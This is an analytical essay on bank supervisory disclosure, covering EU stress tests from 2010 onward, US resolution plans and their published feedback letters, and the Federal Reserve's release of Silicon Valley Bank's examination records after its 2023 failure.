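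The 2010 stress test scenario was much milder than the recession the banks had just survived. According to CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010), the scenario had zero growth in the EU economy in 2010 and a 0.4% contraction in 2011. The economy had actually shrunk by 4.2% in 2009. Under the scenario, the banks' combined capital ratio fell only from 10.3% to 9.2%, and government capital accounted for about 1.2 points of that ratio.

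The treatment of government bonds drew the most criticism. A bank's "trading book" holds the bonds it intends to trade, and its "banking book" holds most others. The test cut the value of Greek bonds by 23.1%, Irish bonds by 12.8% and German bonds by 4.7%, but only in the trading book. The Bank for International Settlements' *EU bank stress tests* (2010) points out that banks held the vast majority of their government bonds in the banking book. The test also assumed that no European government would default.

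Suppose a bank with €6 billion of capital held €10 billion of Greek bonds, €2 billion of them in its trading book. The test would have applied its 23.1% cut only to the bonds in the trading book, for a loss of €0.46 billion. The same cut to all the bank's Greek bonds would have cost it €2.31 billion. In March 2012 private investors had to lose more than half the face value of their Greek bonds, which would have cost this bank over €5 billion.

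Five Spanish savings banks, one German bank and one Greek bank failed the test, and another 20 banks passed by less than a percentage point. European bank shares rose by 2% on the next trading day. Some governments had already set up funds for weak banks, and others said money was available. But CEBS had no power to make a bank raise capital. *Banking's Final Exam*, a book on stress testing, gives this as one reason investors reacted less favorably than in the United States.

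### The Irish banks that passed

Allied Irish Banks (AIB) passed the 2010 test by €352 million, according to The Irish Times' *Bank shares rise on stress tests*. The result assumed that AIB would raise the €7.4 billion Ireland's regulator had demanded in March, The Irish Times reported in *Bank of Ireland and AIB make the cut*.

On September 30 the Irish government announced another rescue of AIB. Kelly (2011), *NAMA CAUSED FURTHER AIB BAILOUT*, published a letter in which Joaquín Almunia, a vice president of the European Commission, explained why. NAMA, a state agency, was buying the banks' property loans at a discount. The regulator had assumed that later batches would need the same discount as the first, but the second batch needed a larger one. AIB therefore had to find another €3 billion, more than eight times its margin in the July test. It also struggled to sell its British business,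 and investors would no longer buy its shares, so the state had to provide the money. In November Ireland itself needed a rescue from the EU and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

Almunia blamed a sharper fall in property prices than expected and poor credit management at the banks. The poor credit management emerged only gradually, as NAMA assessed the loans "on-site", and a harsher scenario might not have exposed it. If a bank's accounts overstate what its loans are worth today, a stress test that starts from those accounts will overstate how much capital the bank would have left after a recession.

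Ireland's next test began with the loans. The central bank hired BlackRock Solutions, an outside specialist, to estimate losses at four banks and published its calculations in March 2011. The Central Bank of Ireland's *The Financial Measures Programme Report* (2011) gives these combined figures for the harsher scenario:

| Four Irish banks, 2011–2013 | Billions of euros |
|---|---|
| Capital at the end of 2010 | 13.3 |
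| Money already set aside for bad loans | +9.9 |
| Operating profit | +3.9 |
| Capital raised since the end of 2010 | +3.5 |
| Projected loan losses | −27.7 |
| Losses from selling loans to shrink the banks | −13.2 |
| Capital left | −10.3 |
| Capital needed for a 6% ratio | 8.4 |
| Shortfall | 18.7 |
| Extra safety margin | 5.3 |
| Total to raise | 24.0 |

The report also breaks down the losses by bank and type of loan. AIB, for example, would lose 26.2% of its commercial property loans. Readers who thought that figure too low could substitute their own and recalculate the bank's needs. The rescue program provided up to €35 billion for the banks, so the central bank could publish a large shortfall along with a way to fill it. Private investors bought about a third of Bank of Ireland that July, although the other three banks remained dependent on the state.

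### The 2011 test and Dexia

The European Banking Authority (EBA) replaced CEBS in 2011 and tried to restore confidence in the tests. Its scenario was somewhat harsher. Banks now had to set aside money against government bonds in the banking book, according to the EBA's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report*, but they still did not have to value those bonds at stressed market prices. By Ellahie's count, the EBA also increased the number of figures it published for each bank from 142 to 3,200, including the bank's loans and government bonds by country.

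Only eight banks failed the 2011 test, but Agence Europe's *8 banks fail and 16 banks scrape through stress tests* (2011) notes that the results counted about €50 billion of capital that banks had raised by the end of April. Without it, 20 banks would have failed with a combined shortfall of €26.8 billion, according to an EBA statement quoted in Credit Writedowns' *2011 EU wide stress test results*. The approaching test may therefore have done more good than its results, although banks had other reasons to raise capital that year. The EBA also had trouble enforcing participation. Helaba, a German public-sector bank, withdrew at the last moment when it was about to fail.

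Dexia, a Belgian-French bank, passed comfortably. Less than three months later, in October 2011, the Belgian, French and Luxembourg governments had to break it up and guarantee its borrowing. Dexia financed long-term assets with short-term loans, and lenders had stopped renewing them. The test measured capital and could not show whether lenders would keep renewing the loans, so Dexia's pass gave investors little information about the risk that brought the bank down. AIB's pass, by contrast, had depended on loan values that were too high.

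In December the EBA valued government bonds at market prices, raised the required capital ratio to 9% and found a shortfall of €114.7 billion. Much of the increase from July's €2.5 billion came from the higher requirement. Still, the new figure probably didn't surprise investors who had doubted the July one.

### The 2014 asset review

The European Central Bank (ECB) was due to take over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in November 2014. It would share the blame for any losses it had overlooked, so it had a strong reason to look for them before it took over. In its asset quality review, examiners checked loan files at 130 banks, revalued collateral and applied a common definition of bad loans. They reduced the value of the banks' assets by about €48 billion and reclassified €136 billion of loans and other exposures as non-performing.

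The stress test then started from the corrected figures. Suppose a bank reports a capital ratio of 10% and the hypothetical recession would lower it by 4 points. The bank would pass with 6%. If the review first finds that overvalued loans inflated the ratio by 1 point, the bank ends with 5% and fails.

Of the 25 banks that failed the test, 12 had already raised enough capital by the time the ECB published the results. The others had six to nine months to cover their shortfalls. Europe still had no common policy for banks that could not raise the capital, according to *Regulatory Stress Testing and Bank Performance* (Ahnert, Vogt and colleagues, 2020). Monte dei Paschi, an Italian bank, had the largest remaining shortfall. It raised capital in 2015, did badly again in the 2016 test and needed a state rescue in 2017.

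### How investors reacted to passes and failures

Ahnert and colleagues studied five European tests from 2010 to 2018 and seven US tests from 2012 to 2018. On the day investors could first trade on the results, the average abnormal return was +0.50% for banks that passed and −1.74% for banks that failed. The cost of insuring the banks' debt against default fell by 0.52% of its previous level for those that passed and rose by 0.83% for those that failed. The reactions in Europe and the United States did not differ significantly.

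The estimate for failures is imprecise because it is based on only 31 share price reactions. Tested banks overall gained an average of 0.33% when the results came out, but they had lost 0.21% when supervisors announced the tests, and the combined effect was not statistically different from zero.

The loss of credibility is clearest in the individual European tests. Banks that passed in 2010 had an average abnormal return of 1.14%, while those that passed in 2011 had only 0.11%, which was not statistically significant. Ahnert and colleagues link the weaker reaction to the 2010 test's failure to detect the trouble in Ireland. That is plausible, but the worsening debt crisis in summer 2011 could also have contributed.

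Investors could not have predicted all the failures from public information. Ahnert and colleagues built a model from banks' accounts and the share price reaction when each test was announced. It identified 8 of 16 failures and flagged two banks that passed. Banks the model flagged raised unusually large amounts of capital in the 180 days before the results, so some of the benefit of publication may come before the results are out.

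### Exposure data and the pass mark

A lenient test can still produce useful data. Investors who thought a 23.1% loss on Greek bonds was too optimistic could apply a 50% loss to a bank's published holdings instead. By that calculation, the example bank would lose €5 billion of its €6 billion of capital, even if it had officially passed. The BIS reported that markets in 2010 welcomed the consistent figures on government bond holdings despite the criticism of the scenario.

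*Supervisors as information producers* (Petrella and Resti, 2013) examines which part of the 2011 stress test disclosure mattered to investors. Bianchi, in *The Reasons Why the 2011 Stress Tests Did Work*, describes the paper's two hypotheses. The "zoom" hypothesis is that investors value the detailed data on a bank's present condition, while the "stress" hypothesis is that they value the projections of how it would fare in a recession. If only the data mattered, supervisors could publish them and discuss the projections privately with each bank.

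Petrella and Resti found evidence for both. Share prices responded to the detailed historical data and to measures of the banks' vulnerability in the scenario. This is consistent with the tiny average reaction that Ahnert and colleagues found, because gains at some banks can offset losses at others. Petrella and Resti also found that government bond holdings were related to share price reactions when considered alone, but not after accounting for other differences between banks.

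Ellahie's results are more favorable to the exposure data. After the 2011 release, the data helped predict which banks' shares and default insurance would do better or worse. The gap between buying and selling prices for tested banks' securities also narrowed moderately, a sign that some investors no longer knew much more than others. But measures of uncertainty about what the banks were worth rose, and Ellahie could not tell whether this was because the disclosures were too imprecise or because the debt crisis was getting worse.

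Together, the studies support publishing exposures even when the scenario is open to dispute. They give less support to publishing a pass or fail result, which adds little to a published capital ratio and can embarrass the supervisor if a bank that passed soon needs a rescue.

### Whether the loss estimates were accurate

A bank may need a rescue shortly after a stress test even if the test's loss estimates were sound, because the real economy may have done worse than the scenario. *Backtesting European Stress Tests*, by Camara, Pessarossi and Philippon, therefore uses each bank's published projections to estimate how its losses depended on growth, unemployment and other economic conditions. It then predicts losses from the actual conditions and compares them with the real losses.

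The predictions were informative and unbiased on average across the EU. The study found no sign that they favored banks of a particular size or type of ownership, but it found some evidence that they understated risk in countries whose banking systems were already weak. Results can therefore be unbiased on average and still mislead investors about the banks that worry them most.

Niepmann and Stebunovs used the same method to look for gaming, comparing the models that 50 banks used in 2014 with those they used in 2016. The banks whose losses would have risen most under their old models tended to make the changes that reduced losses most. If all 50 had kept their 2014 models, their projected losses in 2016 would have been higher by an average of 2.8% of their capital. The average was 12% for the 20 banks that benefited most.

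The new models predicted actual losses no worse overall than the old ones, so some changes may have been real improvements. But the banks whose model changes cut projected losses most saw larger rises in their share prices, while the cost of insuring their debt also rose. Niepmann and Stebunovs conclude that investors expected lower capital requirements and larger dividends rather than safer banks. European banks can game a stress test more directly than American ones because they run the models themselves.

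### Public capital requirements and confidential letters

European supervisors dropped the pass mark from their stress tests in 2016 but kept publishing each bank's results, which now feed into the ECB's annual review of the bank. In that review, supervisors score the bank's business model, management, capital and liquidity, and tell it what to fix. The scores and the decision letter stay confidential, much like a CAMELS rating and an American examination report.

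The review also sets a "Pillar 2 requirement", extra capital for risks that the general minimum does not cover well. The ECB has published this figure for individual banks since January 2020. Part of it must consist of common equity:

common equity requirement = 4.5% minimum + 56.25% × Pillar 2 requirement + buffers

A bank with a 2% Pillar 2 requirement and buffers of 3.5% needs 4.5% + 1.125% + 3.5%, or about 9.1%. A rival with the same buffers and a 3% Pillar 2 requirement needs about 9.7%. Investors can see that supervisors consider the rival riskier, but usually can't tell whether the concern is its loans or its directors.

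Investors need the number to judge how close a bank is to falling below its full requirement. As in the United States, a bank that falls below it faces limits on payouts, which in Europe include interest on some of its bonds. The ECB also gives each bank "Pillar 2 guidance", a further amount of capital based largely on its stress test result. A bank that misses this target does not face the same automatic limits, and the ECB does not publish the target for named banks.

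This arrangement lets supervisors write frankly about a bank while still warning investors. The warning is crude and normally changes only once a year. Supervisors could also hesitate to raise a requirement that everyone will see. The ECB began publishing the figures when most large banks had plenty of capital, so the early years are a poor guide to how depositors would react in a panic.

### Tests reported only in aggregate

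The EBA published its latest EU-wide stress test results, covering 64 banks, in August 2025. In a hypothetical severe recession, the banks lost a combined €547 billion, and their common equity ratio fell by 3.7 percentage points to about 12%. The ECB runs a parallel test of other banks it supervises. It has published results for each of these banks since 2021, but in much less detail.

The ECB reports only totals and general findings for its more experimental tests. It did this for its 2022 test of climate risk and its 2024 test of how 109 banks would recover from a cyberattack, since naming the slowest banks to recover could have helped attackers choose a target. It planned to do the same for its 2026 test of geopolitical risk, in which each bank designs a crisis that would reduce its capital by a set amount. A ranking from that test would mean little because the crises differ from bank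 to bank.

The Bank of England varies its stress tests from year to year. In 2024 its staff ran a test with their own models, without asking banks for new projections, and published only combined results. In December 2025 it published individual results for the seven largest UK banks and building societies. Their combined common equity ratio fell in the test from 14.5% to a low of 11.0%. None had to raise capital. The Bank now plans a full test every two years and can use less detailed or exploratory tests in between.

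Aggregate reporting makes it easier to try out uncertain methods, because a mistake will not damage a particular bank. But if CEBS had published only totals in 2010, investors would have seen a comfortable 9.2% capital ratio and not which banks held Greek bonds.

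## Public and confidential sections of bank resolution plans

Supervisors can also publish one part of a document and keep the rest confidential. US law requires this split for resolution plans, in which large banks explain how they could fail without a taxpayer rescue or serious damage to the economy. The bank writes both parts, and regulators then publish their own assessment of the plan.

### What section 165(d) requires

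Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act requires bank holding companies with at least $250 billion of assets, and some with between $100 billion and $250 billion, to show the Federal Reserve and the FDIC how they could go through an ordinary bankruptcy quickly and without seriously harming the financial system. The eight largest US banks file every two years, alternating between full plans and shorter "targeted" ones, and most others file every three years. Whether a bank must file can change. American Express was exempt from 2019 until August 2024, when it moved into a higher regulatory category, and it had to file again by October 2025 (American Express, 2025).

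If both agencies find that a plan is "not credible" or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy, the bank must revise it. If the bank fails to do so, the agencies can raise its capital or liquidity requirements or limit its growth, and after two more years they can order it to sell businesses.

The Federal Reserve and FDIC's rule *Resolution Plans Required*, last revised in 2019, distinguishes two levels of weakness in a plan. A *deficiency* could undermine the plan's feasibility, and only a deficiency can lead to the penalties. A *shortcoming* raises questions about feasibility, but at least one of the agencies does not consider it a deficiency.

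### How the rule divides each plan

The split between public and confidential sections dates from the first version of the rule, in 2011. The Federal Reserve and FDIC reported that commenters were concerned about confidentiality. The agencies replied that the plans would contain detailed internal information that companies do not normally publish, and that releasing it would reduce the quality of what banks submitted. This is the candor argument again, although here the law requires banks to produce the information.

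The public section is an executive summary. Part 243 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) lists 11 items that it must cover where they are material. The table groups these items into six rows. The agencies defended secrecy for the plans as a whole rather than item by item, so the last column gives the most plausible reason for withholding each kind of detail.

| Subject | Public section | Confidential section | Probable reason for secrecy |
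|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Main legal entities, core businesses, foreign operations, supervisors, senior officers and planning governance | How each business depends on particular entities and services | Rivals or attackers could find weak points |
| Finances | Assets, liabilities, capital and main sources of funding, for the group or its segments | Finances of each main entity and its needs in a failure | Creditors could abandon the weakest entity first |
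| Derivatives | A description of trading and hedging | Major counterparties and how the bank would close out its contracts | Traders could exploit forced sales |
| Payment systems | The important systems the bank belongs to | How the bank would keep its access | Other members could cut their dealings early |
| Information systems | A general description | A detailed inventory | Hackers could choose targets |
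| Strategy | An outline, including the range of possible buyers | Detailed steps, obstacles and sale plans | Buyers could wait for a lower price |

The Federal Reserve (2025) says the agencies require a public section "to foster transparency". Banks can also use it to warn investors that they, not taxpayers, are supposed to bear the losses. JPMorgan Chase tells its bondholders this directly on its web page *Material Entities*.

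### What readers can learn from JPMorgan's plan

JPMorgan Chase (2025) published the public section of its latest plan, a targeted one, in more than 100 pages. Its strategy, called "single point of entry", would put only the parent company into bankruptcy:

1. The bank monitors its capital and cash against preset triggers. The parent must file while the group still has enough money to keep its main subsidiaries running.
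2. The parent hands nearly all its remaining assets, apart from its ownership of those subsidiaries, to an intermediate holding company. That company passes money to subsidiaries that need it.
3. The parent files for bankruptcy and asks the court to let it transfer the subsidiaries to a new, debt-free company owned by a trust. The court would have to agree within 48 hours or by 5 p.m. on the first business day, whichever is later.
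4. The subsidiaries stay open while the group sells businesses and winds down most of its trading. The parent's shareholders and creditors bear the losses.

The filing is specific about what would be left of JPMorgan. The company has identified 21 businesses it could sell and assumes it would sell five: asset management, the global private bank, lending on apartment buildings and similar property, car loans, and part of its credit card business. The main bank would lose about 45% of its assets, the securities firms would shrink by more than 85% on average, and what remained would resemble a large regional bank.

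The filing also gives some of the assumptions. The crisis before bankruptcy lasts less than 30 days, rating agencies cut the bank's debt to below investment grade, nobody offers it private capital, and five named parts of the group suffer material losses. The filing describes this scenario without giving the size of any of those losses, and describes the triggers without giving their levels.

Without these figures, outsiders cannot check the central claim that the bank would have enough capital to carry out its plan. In simplified form, the claim is:

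loss-absorbing resources − losses before bankruptcy ≥ capital the surviving subsidiaries need

The public description of JPMorgan's resolution plan reports $547 billion of loss-absorbing resources at the end of 2024, including long-term debt that a court could write off or convert into shares. Whether the plan would work also depends on how much the group had lost and how much its subsidiaries needed, which the description does not give. In an invented example, the subsidiaries need $200 billion. If the group had lost $250 billion, $297 billion would remain and the plan would work. If it had lost $400 billion, only $147 billion would remain, which is $53 billion too little.

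The Federal Reserve's published stress test, which estimates losses in a severe recession, helps only a little. JPMorgan's scenario starts with the same kind of recession but adds losses that affect JPMorgan alone, and those added losses push the parent into bankruptcy.

### From general criticism to published letters

At first the regulators disclosed little more than the banks did. In August 2014 they announced that they had found serious faults in the plans of 11 large banks. They said the plans made unrealistic assumptions about how customers, trading partners and other regulators would behave, and that the banks had failed to make or even identify the necessary changes to their structure. The FDIC considered all 11 plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not join that finding, so the banks faced no legal penalties. The letters to individual banks stayed confidential and the public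 criticism was the same for all 11, so investors could not tell which plans were worst.

In April 2016 the agencies published their letters to the eight largest US banks, with some passages redacted:

| Verdict on the 2015 plan | Banks |
|---|---|
| Both agencies found it not credible | Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street, Wells Fargo |
| Only the FDIC found it not credible | Goldman Sachs |
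| Only the Federal Reserve found it not credible | Morgan Stanley |
| Neither agency found it not credible | Citigroup |

The letters explained the faults. In JPMorgan's, for example, the agencies criticized how the bank estimated the cash its subsidiaries would need. The GAO also called that month for the agencies to publish their criteria for judging the plans, and the agencies released an assessment framework along with the letters. Readers could see from it that the agencies were judging matters such as capital, liquidity, governance and derivatives, but could not apply the criteria themselves because the evidence was in the confidential sections.

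The five banks faulted by both agencies had until October 2016 to fix the deficiencies. Four did, but Wells Fargo did not. In December the agencies barred it from setting up new international banking entities or buying non-bank subsidiaries. They lifted the limits in April 2017, after it had corrected its plan. These outcomes show that the letters got banks to correct their plans, but the threat of penalties could have produced the same corrections if the letters had been secret.

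In June 2024 the agencies found weaknesses in four of the eight largest banks' 2023 plans, those of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan. All four weaknesses concerned derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. A failing bank would need to close out or transfer thousands of these contracts, and the cost could change within days if markets moved. The agencies found that JPMorgan could not update its forecasts quickly enough for new market conditions.

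The FDIC considered Citigroup's weakness a deficiency, but the Federal Reserve considered it only a shortcoming, so under the 2019 rule it counted as a shortcoming. The agencies announced their disagreement, so creditors learned that one of the two regulators considered Citigroup's plan not credible. In an ordinary examination, the secrecy rules would have hidden such a disagreement.

### The 2026 letters

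On May 22, 2026, the agencies published their feedback letters on the plans filed in July 2025. According to the FDIC's *Agencies Publish Resolution Plan Feedback Letters* (2026), the agencies found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the plans of the eight largest US banks or of 56 foreign banks, and the four banks had fixed their derivatives weaknesses.

The individual letters qualify that good news. In their letter to Citigroup, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2026) describe a separate, unresolved shortcoming from the bank's 2021 plan, about the quality and management of its data. They trace it to many of the same failings as a public consent order from October 2020 and do not expect to close it until Citigroup has dealt with those failings. Citigroup highlighted the "closure of our 2023 Shortcoming" in its press statement, but anyone who also read the letter could see that an older problem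 remained.

The letter also describes a test in which the agencies asked Citigroup what it would do if its subsidiaries needed more money after bankruptcy than the group had available. Citigroup's options included selling assets faster, delaying less important payments and borrowing from the Federal Reserve's discount window. The agencies concluded that the bank could identify such a shortfall and move money to the right subsidiaries. They did not publish the size of the shortfall they tested, so readers must trust that the test was demanding. The agencies relied partly on reports by the bank's own risk managers and internal auditors to confirm that Citigroup had fixed its derivatives weakness.

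Some verdicts are less detailed. The Federal Reserve's *Agency Feedback Letters for 2026* (2026) lists one template letter for 53 foreign banks. A template may be reasonable for banks with small US operations, but investors can't learn from it how those banks differ.

The letter to American Express, published on September 29, is an awkward middle case because the agencies expressed "significant uncertainty" about whether the company's plan was feasible but found no formal deficiency (Sanneh, 2026, *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*). Jonathan Gould, who sits on the FDIC's board as Comptroller of the Currency, voted against sending it. *OCC Comptroller Gould Votes Against Resolution Plan Feedback for American Express* (2026) reports his objection that the agencies told the company to address significant concerns without detailing them or explaining what would happen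 if it did not. This is a fair criticism of the letter as disclosure, because a vague public warning can hurt a bank's reputation without giving investors enough information to judge whether the concern is justified.

In a statement published by the OCC in May, Gould also made a broader complaint, that the agencies use feedback letters to impose binding requirements without first asking for public comment. In the 2024 letters, for instance, the agencies told the largest banks to build an "assurance framework", a system for testing whether they could carry out their plans. Publishing the letters lets outsiders object to new requirements, but only after the agencies have imposed them.

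### Evidence from investors

There is little evidence on whether investors learn anything from the public sections or the letters. One relevant working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Nicola Cetorelli and James Traina's *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"* (2018), compared banks that had to write living wills with a weighted combination of other banks, chosen to resemble them before the requirement. It estimated that the requirement raised a bank's cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points a year, or $220,000 on every $100 million of funding. Most of the increase came from shareholders demanding higher returns, and the cost of deposits did not change measurably.

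Cetorelli and Traina interpret this to mean that investors became less confident of a government rescue. That is plausible, but the same large banks also faced other new rules after 2010, and the comparison may not fully separate the effects of those rules from the effect of living wills. The study also measures the effect of having to write a plan rather than publishing part of it, so investors could have reacted the same way if every page had been secret.

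An event study of the letters would also be difficult because the agencies published all eight verdicts on the same day in April 2016, and JPMorgan reported its quarterly earnings that morning. JPMorgan's shares rose, but almost certainly not because the agencies had rejected its plan.

In the 2016 letters, regulators publicly told five of the country's largest banks that their plans for failure were not credible, and depositors did not rush to withdraw their money. But a bad plan does not make a bank more likely to fail soon, and these banks were profitable and the economy was calm. The same letter could be more dangerous for a bank that investors already expected to collapse.

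### Whether the public sections are boilerplate

Critics call the public sections boilerplate, and some of the text supports this criticism. The opening of JPMorgan's 2025 filing repeats much of the opening of JPMorgan Chase (2023). One of the few substantive changes is that the bank now aims to avoid systemic harm to "U.S. financial markets", where it previously wrote "U.S. or global". A passage about capital triggers appears twice on the same page of the 2025 filing. The bank also praises its "fortress balance sheet" several times.

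The rule encourages some of this repetition. The contents page of Citigroup (2012) has nearly the same headings as the one American Express used 13 years later, because both banks followed the list in the regulation. Each bank decides how long its public section is. American Express filled 27 pages, while the glossary of Citigroup's *2025 Resolution Plan Public Section* (2025) begins on page 65.

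Still, JPMorgan's filing contains more than standard phrases. It names the businesses it would sell, estimates how far the bank would shrink and describes the regulators' criticism of its previous plan. It also reports changes made after the bank failures of 2023, including an assumption that customers would withdraw more money in a crisis. A bondholder can learn who would bear the losses and in what order the bank would act. But almost none of this lets the bondholder judge whether the plan would work.

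Banks' main defense is that more detail would help competitors or start runs. How convincing this is depends on the detail:

- **Trigger levels.** Suppose a bank announced that its parent would file for bankruptcy if its liquid assets fell to $300 billion. If investors believed they had fallen to $320 billion, they would have a strong reason to withdraw their money at once, which could push the bank below the trigger. The case for secrecy is strong here.
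- **Buyers and prices.** If a rival knew that it was the only likely buyer of a business, or the lowest price the bank would accept, it could offer less. This is also a good reason for secrecy, at least while the sale plan is current.
- **Losses in the imagined failure.** The case is weaker. The Federal Reserve already publishes each large bank's projected losses in a severe recession, and banks have not suffered runs as a result. A bank could publish total losses and the margin by which its resources would exceed its needs, without revealing which subsidiary was weakest.

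Regulators could also release the confidential sections after a few years, as the Federal Reserve does with details of discount-window loans. But a resolution plan may stay sensitive for longer than loan details. JPMorgan writes that the core of its strategy has been consistent for more than a decade, so an old playbook could reveal how the current triggers work. Old loss estimates would be safer to release.

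Even a fully public plan could be wrong. Gould thinks the failure of one of the largest banks would "almost certainly not" go according to plan, and none of the eight has ever used its plan. Publishing the assumptions would at least let outsiders look for those most likely to prove false, such as the assumption that a bankruptcy court would approve a huge transfer within about two days.

### A proposal to end the public section for some plans

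The FDIC requires separate plans from large insured banks because the FDIC, not a bankruptcy court, would take over a failed bank. Its 2024 rule, *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions*, requires full plans from banks with at least $100 billion of assets and shorter filings from those with at least $50 billion but less than $100 billion. These plans also have public sections, and the FDIC released 12 of those sections in August 2025.

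In June 2026 the FDIC proposed abolishing those public sections. Banks would submit only a confidential filing, and the proposal would remove more than half of the current content requirements, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions*. In explaining the changes, FDIC chairman Travis Hill criticized the agency's past reliance on "lengthy narrative plans" instead of the key information it would need to deal with a failed bank, the ABA Banking Journal reported. The FDIC set an August 31 deadline for public comments (KPMG, 2026).

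Freshfields notes that the proposal would not change the section 165(d) plans. JPMorgan and Citigroup would therefore keep publishing theirs. Those plans may still change later. In *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters*, Hill said he expected to discuss parts of the process with the Federal Reserve.

The public would lose the most information about banks whose parent companies do not file a section 165(d) plan. American Express, for example, did not file one between 2019 and 2024. For these banks, the bank-level public section is the only part of any resolution plan that outsiders can read. Hill's criticism of long narratives is a good reason to shorten the plans, but not to withhold them from the public entirely. The FDIC could instead require each bank to publish a page of comparable figures, such as its uninsured deposits and the assets it could quickly sell to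 repay them.

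## Silicon Valley Bank's examination records, published after its failure

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served technology start-ups, failed on March 10, 2023. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published confidential examination reports, ratings and letters about the bank going back to 2017. Outsiders can rarely read what examiners told a large bank before a run, but these documents include much of it, so readers can consider whether earlier publication would have helped.

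### What the Federal Reserve released

Three days after the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) promised to publish a review of its own supervision by May 1. Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision, led the review, and staff who had not supervised the bank wrote it. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warns that the staff had the benefit of hindsight and that a longer investigation might reach different conclusions.

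The Federal Reserve released 25 documents with the review, including six from CAMELS examinations and a draft memorandum of understanding dated the day the bank failed. It was free to release them because Exemption 8 permits secrecy but does not require it. The Federal Reserve said that the "substantial public interest outweighs the need to maintain the information's confidentiality". It justified the release on the grounds that the events were exceptional, so it did not commit to releasing such records after the next failure.

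Most of the released documents were letters and reports the bank had already received. The release left out examiners' emails, interview notes and most internal surveillance reports. Tarullo points out that outsiders often can't tell whether an examiner raised the right concern and someone more senior overruled it.

### What examiners knew and when

| Date | What examiners and their colleagues recorded |
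|---|---|
| May 2021 | The bank keeps a composite rating of 2 and a liquidity rating of 1 |
| November 2021 | Six findings on liquidity, two of them requiring immediate attention |
| May 2022 | Three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| June 2022 | An internal report lists the bank among those with the largest unrealized bond losses relative to capital |
| August 2022 | The composite and management ratings fall to 3 and the liquidity rating to 2 |
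| November 2022 | A finding that the bank's interest-rate model is unreliable |
| December 2022 | A memo to senior officials calls liquidity the bank's greatest exposure in a recession |
| February 2023 | A briefing for the Federal Reserve's board uses the bank as an example of the risks from rising rates |

From July 2022, the bank had to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of withdrawals in its own stress test. At the end of August, it was about $18 billion short. In October it changed two assumptions in the test, which cut the amount required by about $13 billion without adding any cash. Examiners knew about the change and planned to evaluate it in 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* concludes that they could have ordered the bank to raise more liquidity immediately. Instead, they accepted its description of the 30-day shortfall as merely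 "operational".

The bank had also put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. A rough formula for the loss is:

loss ≈ value of bonds × duration × rise in interest rates

Duration measures how sensitive a bond's price is to interest rates. The bank's bonds had an average duration of 6.2 years, so a 2.5 percentage point rise in rates would reduce the value of every $100 billion of bonds by about $15.5 billion. The bank's reported equity at the end of 2022 was about $15 billion.

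The bank had breached its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how it managed this risk but raised them only as written advice or spoken remarks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. They postponed a full examination of the risk until the third quarter of 2023. In November 2022 they decided to lower the bank's rating for sensitivity to market risk from 2 to 3, but the bank failed before they sent the letter notifying it.

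Enforcement was just as slow. The new supervisory team considered a downgrade in late 2021, but colleagues thought there was too little evidence because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months earlier. After the August 2022 downgrade, the Federal Reserve and California's regulator began drafting a memorandum of understanding, which was still unfinished when the bank failed. Finishing it sooner might have forced the bank to fix its problems, but it would not have warned depositors because the memorandum was confidential.

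### What investors and depositors could see

Much of the worst news was already public:

| Fact about the bank | In public filings? |
|---|---|
| Market value of its bonds | Yes, in the notes to its accounts |
| Share of deposits that were uninsured (94%) | Yes, from its regulatory reports |
| Failed internal liquidity stress tests | No |
| Weaker assumptions in those tests | No |
| Breaches of its interest-rate limits | No |
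| CAMELS ratings and open findings | No |

Tarullo cites a calculation that the bank's equity at the end of 2022 would have been −$3 billion, not $15 billion, if it had valued its bonds at market prices. An outsider could have made a similar calculation from the published accounts. But capital rules let the bank ignore most losses on bonds it had not sold, so its official capital ratios looked healthy.

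The Federal Reserve's public reports were little help to someone worried about Silicon Valley Bank in particular. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, the agency explained in its November 2022 report on supervision how falling bond prices affected banks' capital and liquidity, but judged their financial condition to be generally sound.

Depositors ran after the bank itself drew attention to its losses. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion of capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after. The actual and expected withdrawals together came to about 85% of its deposits.

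### Whether the findings identified the fatal weakness

The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Grouping the Federal Reserve's list by subject shows where examiners had concentrated their criticism:

| Subject | Open findings |
|---|---|
| Information technology, data and vendors | 15 |
| Liquidity | 6 |
| Lending and credit losses | 3 |
| Board, risk management and internal audit | 3 |
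| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 |
| Interest-rate risk | 1 |
| Trust services | 1 |

Nearly half of the examiners' findings at Silicon Valley Bank concerned technology, data and vendors. Only one concerned the interest-rate risk that had wiped out the bank's equity at market prices. Someone who saw only the number of findings would have learned that the bank was badly managed, but not that it was vulnerable to a run.

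The six liquidity findings came closer. Examiners wrote in November 2021 that the bank's new deposits were mostly uninsured and that its stress test did not suit its depositors. But they were criticizing the bank's methods, and in August 2022, after the bank had failed its own test, they still told it that its liquidity was sufficient. Tarullo finds no sign that they saw the danger of having so many large depositors in one industry, who could all need cash at once. A liquidity review still under way when the bank failed included a worst case in which depositors withdrew another $27 billion within 30 days, far less than the bank actually lost in one day.

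Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, argued in testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners needed to pay more attention to core financial risks. The list of findings supports this. But technology findings can matter for other reasons, and examiners could have covered both technology and core financial risks. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) offers a different explanation, that supervisors did not adapt their approach as the bank's risks changed.

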